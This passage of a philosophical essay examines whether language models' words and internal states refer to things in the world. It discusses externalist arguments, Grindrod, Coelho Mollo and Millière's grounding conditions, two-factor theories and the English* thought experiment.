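Green agrees with Koch that models' words refer, but offers a simpler argument. It relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a certain language with a certain grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence *Mbwa anabweka* knowing that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, but not what the sentence means. *Mbwa* would still refer to dogs, and the sentence would be true if the dog was barking. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would not form words, because grammar had no part in producing the shapes.

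Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so they perform phatic acts and their words have their usual meanings. This argument covers words like "unless" as well as the names and words for kinds of things that Koch's argument deals with. Green points out that it also avoids the common mistake of confusing what a word means in a language with what a speaker means by it. If a neighbour points to a wolfhound and calls it a deerhound, she means the wolfhound, but her word refers to another breed. A model's words may therefore have meanings even if the model never means anything by them.

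This is the simplest of the externalist arguments, but it assumes a language whose words already have meanings. *Mbwa* refers to dogs when Green says it because Swahili speakers use it for dogs. If a program invented a grammar and vocabulary that nobody had used, it could produce grammatical sentences in them without referring to anything.

Hattangadi and Schoubye can also ask which language a string belongs to and which of its meanings applies. Green considers a similar problem with "Aristotle", the name of both a philosopher and a Greek shipping magnate. If both uses are common in the training text, the name is ambiguous, but the context often shows which man it refers to. It refers to the philosopher in a sentence about the four causes and to the magnate in one about Jackie Onassis. Where the context doesn't settle it, there may be no fact of the matter, which Green thinks is acceptable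 because people's words are sometimes ambiguous in the same way.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name used by a system refers to whatever was the main cause of the information the system received about that name in training. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main cause is a famous boxer, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this by applying their principle to the name in context rather than to a single entry for "Muhammad". This is fairly natural for a transformer, because its vector for the name depends on the rest of the conversation. But when the customer has only just given his name, the relevant cause is the conversation, not the training text, so they would have to extend the principle beyond training.

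### Producers, consumers and copies

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) thinks that much of the debate has applied theories of how thoughts come to be about things, when it should have applied theories of how words do. Grindrod doubts that language models meet the conditions set by the first kind of theory, but argues that their outputs are meaningful under two theories of the second kind.

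Gareth Evans's account of names distinguishes producers from consumers. The producers of a name know its bearer and can supply new information about them. Ann's friends are producers of "Ann", while someone who has only read about her is a consumer, whose use of the name depends on the producers' use. On this view, a language model can use names meaningfully but can't be a producer. This is less of a handicap with the names of people who died long ago. Probably nobody alive today knew Peano, who died in 1932, so even a historian of mathematics is now a consumer of his name.

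The second theory is Ruth Millikan's. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, and their doing so led to more hearts. Millikan thinks words get their functions in a similar way. People keep copying "dog" from one another because it often helps speakers and listeners deal with dogs. A new use inherits that function by being a copy, even if the speaker knows little about dogs. A language model's "dog" is also a copy, though an indirect one, of the uses in its training text.

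A parrot, like a language model, copies its words from people, and Grindrod accepts that a parrot doesn't use a sentence meaningfully just by repeating it. So copying words from people can't be enough to use them meaningfully. Unlike a parrot, a model puts "dog" into new sentences where it fits and leaves it out where it doesn't. If that is why the model counts as using the word and the parrot doesn't, then relations between words are part of what makes something a user of a language, though they still aren't what connects the word "dog" with dogs.

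### What would connect a model's own states with the world

A library book's words refer to things, but nobody thinks that the paper has thoughts about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger claim about language models, that some of the states inside them are about the world. They don't mean that models understand language or are conscious. The final version of their paper came out in February 2026. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, defines the paper's five kinds of grounding along these lines:

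| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation with | Example for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing it stands for | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations used in perception and action | A stored image of a dog, or how to stroke one |
| Relational | Other representations in language | "Barks", "puppy" |
| Communicative | Other speakers' use, as people adjust to each other | Two people settling whether "dog" covers wolves |
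| Epistemic | A store of knowledge | An encyclopedia's entry on dogs |

Cojocariu agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that only referential grounding bears directly on their problem, but thinks the problem remains unsolved. A stored image of a dog is another representation, so one can ask what makes it an image of a dog. Two people can settle whether "dog" covers wolves only if they can already refer to wolves. Connecting "dog" with an encyclopedia does not establish what the encyclopedia's words refer to.

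The final version of the paper sets two conditions for referential grounding:

1. The state stands in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world.
2. It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Smoke meets the first condition, since it carries information about fire, but it doesn't have the function of doing so. A smoke alarm's signal has that function because people chose the design for that purpose. The second condition also allows for mistakes. When burnt toast sets off the alarm, the signal is false, since its function is to indicate fire.

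Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text can meet the first condition indirectly. People write about rain partly because it rains, so a state that responds to talk of rain carries some information about rain. People rely on equally indirect links for what they know about quarks and ancient cities, though a text-trained model relies on such links for everything.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the later training that makes chatbots more helpful and accurate. If a state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, its function depends on how the world is. For example, writing about salt activates a language model's feature for salt, but if training kept that feature because it led to true answers about salt, its function concerns salt rather than writing.

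Whether fine-tuning selects for truth depends on who judges the answers. Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 factual questions and are wrong about 30 of them. They would approve 970 answers from a model that always gave the true answer, but all 1,000 from a model that always gave the answer they believed, so training would favour states that track the raters' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that these beliefs are mostly true, so tracking them nearly coincides with tracking the truth, or that some training uses tests that don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program runs. But a theory of reference has to specify which of two nearly coinciding things a state is about. Fodor's theory faced the same problem with horses and the cows that people mistake for them.

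More tentatively, they suggest that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the position, and changing these states changes the moves the networks predict. Training favours tracking the board because it helps with prediction. But a board game is a particularly easy case. Its rules determine exactly which moves are legal, and the list of moves so far determines the position, whereas nothing comparable links a news report to the weather on the day it describes.

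In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune simple control devices until they work, and asks what makes a language model different. On this theory, there may be no important difference. A thermostat's reading has the function of carrying information about temperature, so it can represent temperature in a modest way. Anyone who finds that absurd probably thinks reference requires something beyond these two conditions, such as understanding.

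### Why cameras and bodies may not matter

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model can do without them if text can meet both conditions. And a model that receives images of dogs might still not know what "dog" means, because it might learn only patterns among pixels, just as the octopus learned patterns among signals. Connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its instructions doesn't help if the instructions are only another kind of text and nothing in the model changes when the robot succeeds or fails.

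The way a system learns can affect how clearly its internal states connect to things in the world. Newer models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are trained on a combination of images, language, and the robot's body position and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some states in these models survive training because they help the robot produce the right result. A state that survived because it helped a robot pick up cups has a clearer connection with cups than one that survived because people liked the model's answers about cups.

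This account of the senses agrees with what externalists hold about words, but perception still plays a part in reference. Someone had to see dogs for there to be a word for them, and a model that gets its reference from text depends on what people have seen.

### Two factors and the number four

If role comes from relations between words and reference comes from history, a two-factor theory seems the obvious compromise. Piantadosi and Hill would be right about role, and the externalists would be right about reference. A text-trained model could have much of the role of "water" and also refer to water, for different reasons.

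Fodor and Lepore asked what would connect the two factors, a word's inferential role and its reference. If neither determines the other, it seems that a word could have the inferential role of "water" but refer to the number four. People would then infer "is wet" and "is good to drink" from a word for a number. Nobody thinks such a word is possible, so a two-factor theory has to explain what rules it out.

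Block answered in 1986 that a word's role determines what kind of connection gives it its reference. People treat "water" as the name of a substance found in rivers and glasses, so it refers to whatever that substance is. On this account, the word's role rules out referents such as the number four and narrows the choice to something like a liquid, and the surroundings determine which liquid it is. If so, the factors are less independent than the theory's name suggests.

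This reply works better for people than for models, because the role Block has in mind includes what people do when they see water or feel thirsty. Relations between words alone can't exclude the number four as the referent of "water", because "river", "wet" and "drink" could all change referents along with it. These relations begin to narrow the choice only once some of those other words refer to something.

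The history of a word's use may better explain what it refers to in a text-trained model. Suppose an engineer swaps "water" and "four" throughout a corpus before training. The model will then write that four freezes in winter and that two plus two is water. Its word "four" has the role of "water" and seems to refer to the liquid rather than the number, because wherever "four" appears in the altered corpus, somebody originally wrote "water", and the chain of communication leads back to the liquid. The word's role and reference match because both come from the same original uses of "water".

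To separate a word's role in text from its reference, one would need a community that had been talking about the number four all along and had somehow come to write that it was wet, fell from clouds and put out fires. No community does this, but the explanation of why role and reference usually match doesn't make it impossible. Fodor and Lepore could still complain that the two-factor theorist has only found two things that usually go together. That seems a fair description, but it is a serious objection only to someone who thinks meaning must be a single thing.

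### The same text with a different history

Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. As with Putnam's shuffled language, its members could write exactly the text that English speakers have written, and a model trained on it would be identical to one trained on ours. Hattangadi and Schoubye conclude that meaning makes no difference to what a model does. They use this conclusion to argue against the philosophers Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who had compared language models to photocopiers, which produce meaningful pages without intending anything.

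A photocopier would also fail this test, since it copies a page of English* and a page of English in the same way, without responding to the meaning of either. Yet Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are usually meaningful, because they preserve the meaning of the original. So a process can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a language model composes new sentences, and no author meant anything by a sentence that nobody has written before. Such a sentence could inherit at most the meaning of its words and the ways of combining them.

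Externalists can accept the example, but it shows that their view gives the holist little help. They would say that the first model's "dog" refers to dogs, and the second model's "dog" refers to whatever speakers of English* use it for. The two models are identical, as are the relations between words in the two bodies of text, so the difference in reference comes entirely from the two communities and their histories. If a computer produced the same weights by chance, without any training text, its words would have no such history, and on most of these theories they would refer to nothing until people began to use them.

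An externalist can therefore hold that a system trained only on text can refer, but must reject the claim that relations between words are enough to fix reference. This supports atomists on one point, since the connection between the word "dog" and dogs comes from outside the vocabulary. But Fodor's claim that each word gets its reference independently of the others doesn't follow. Experts may need to know a good deal of botany to tell beeches from elms, and what everyone else refers to with "beech" depends on how those experts use the word.

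On the externalist account, relations between words also help determine what a name refers to. A model's training text contains many chains for "Aristotle", some leading to the philosopher and some to the shipping magnate. In a sentence about the four causes, the surrounding words determine which chain the name continues. They can do this only because people had already used the name for each man.
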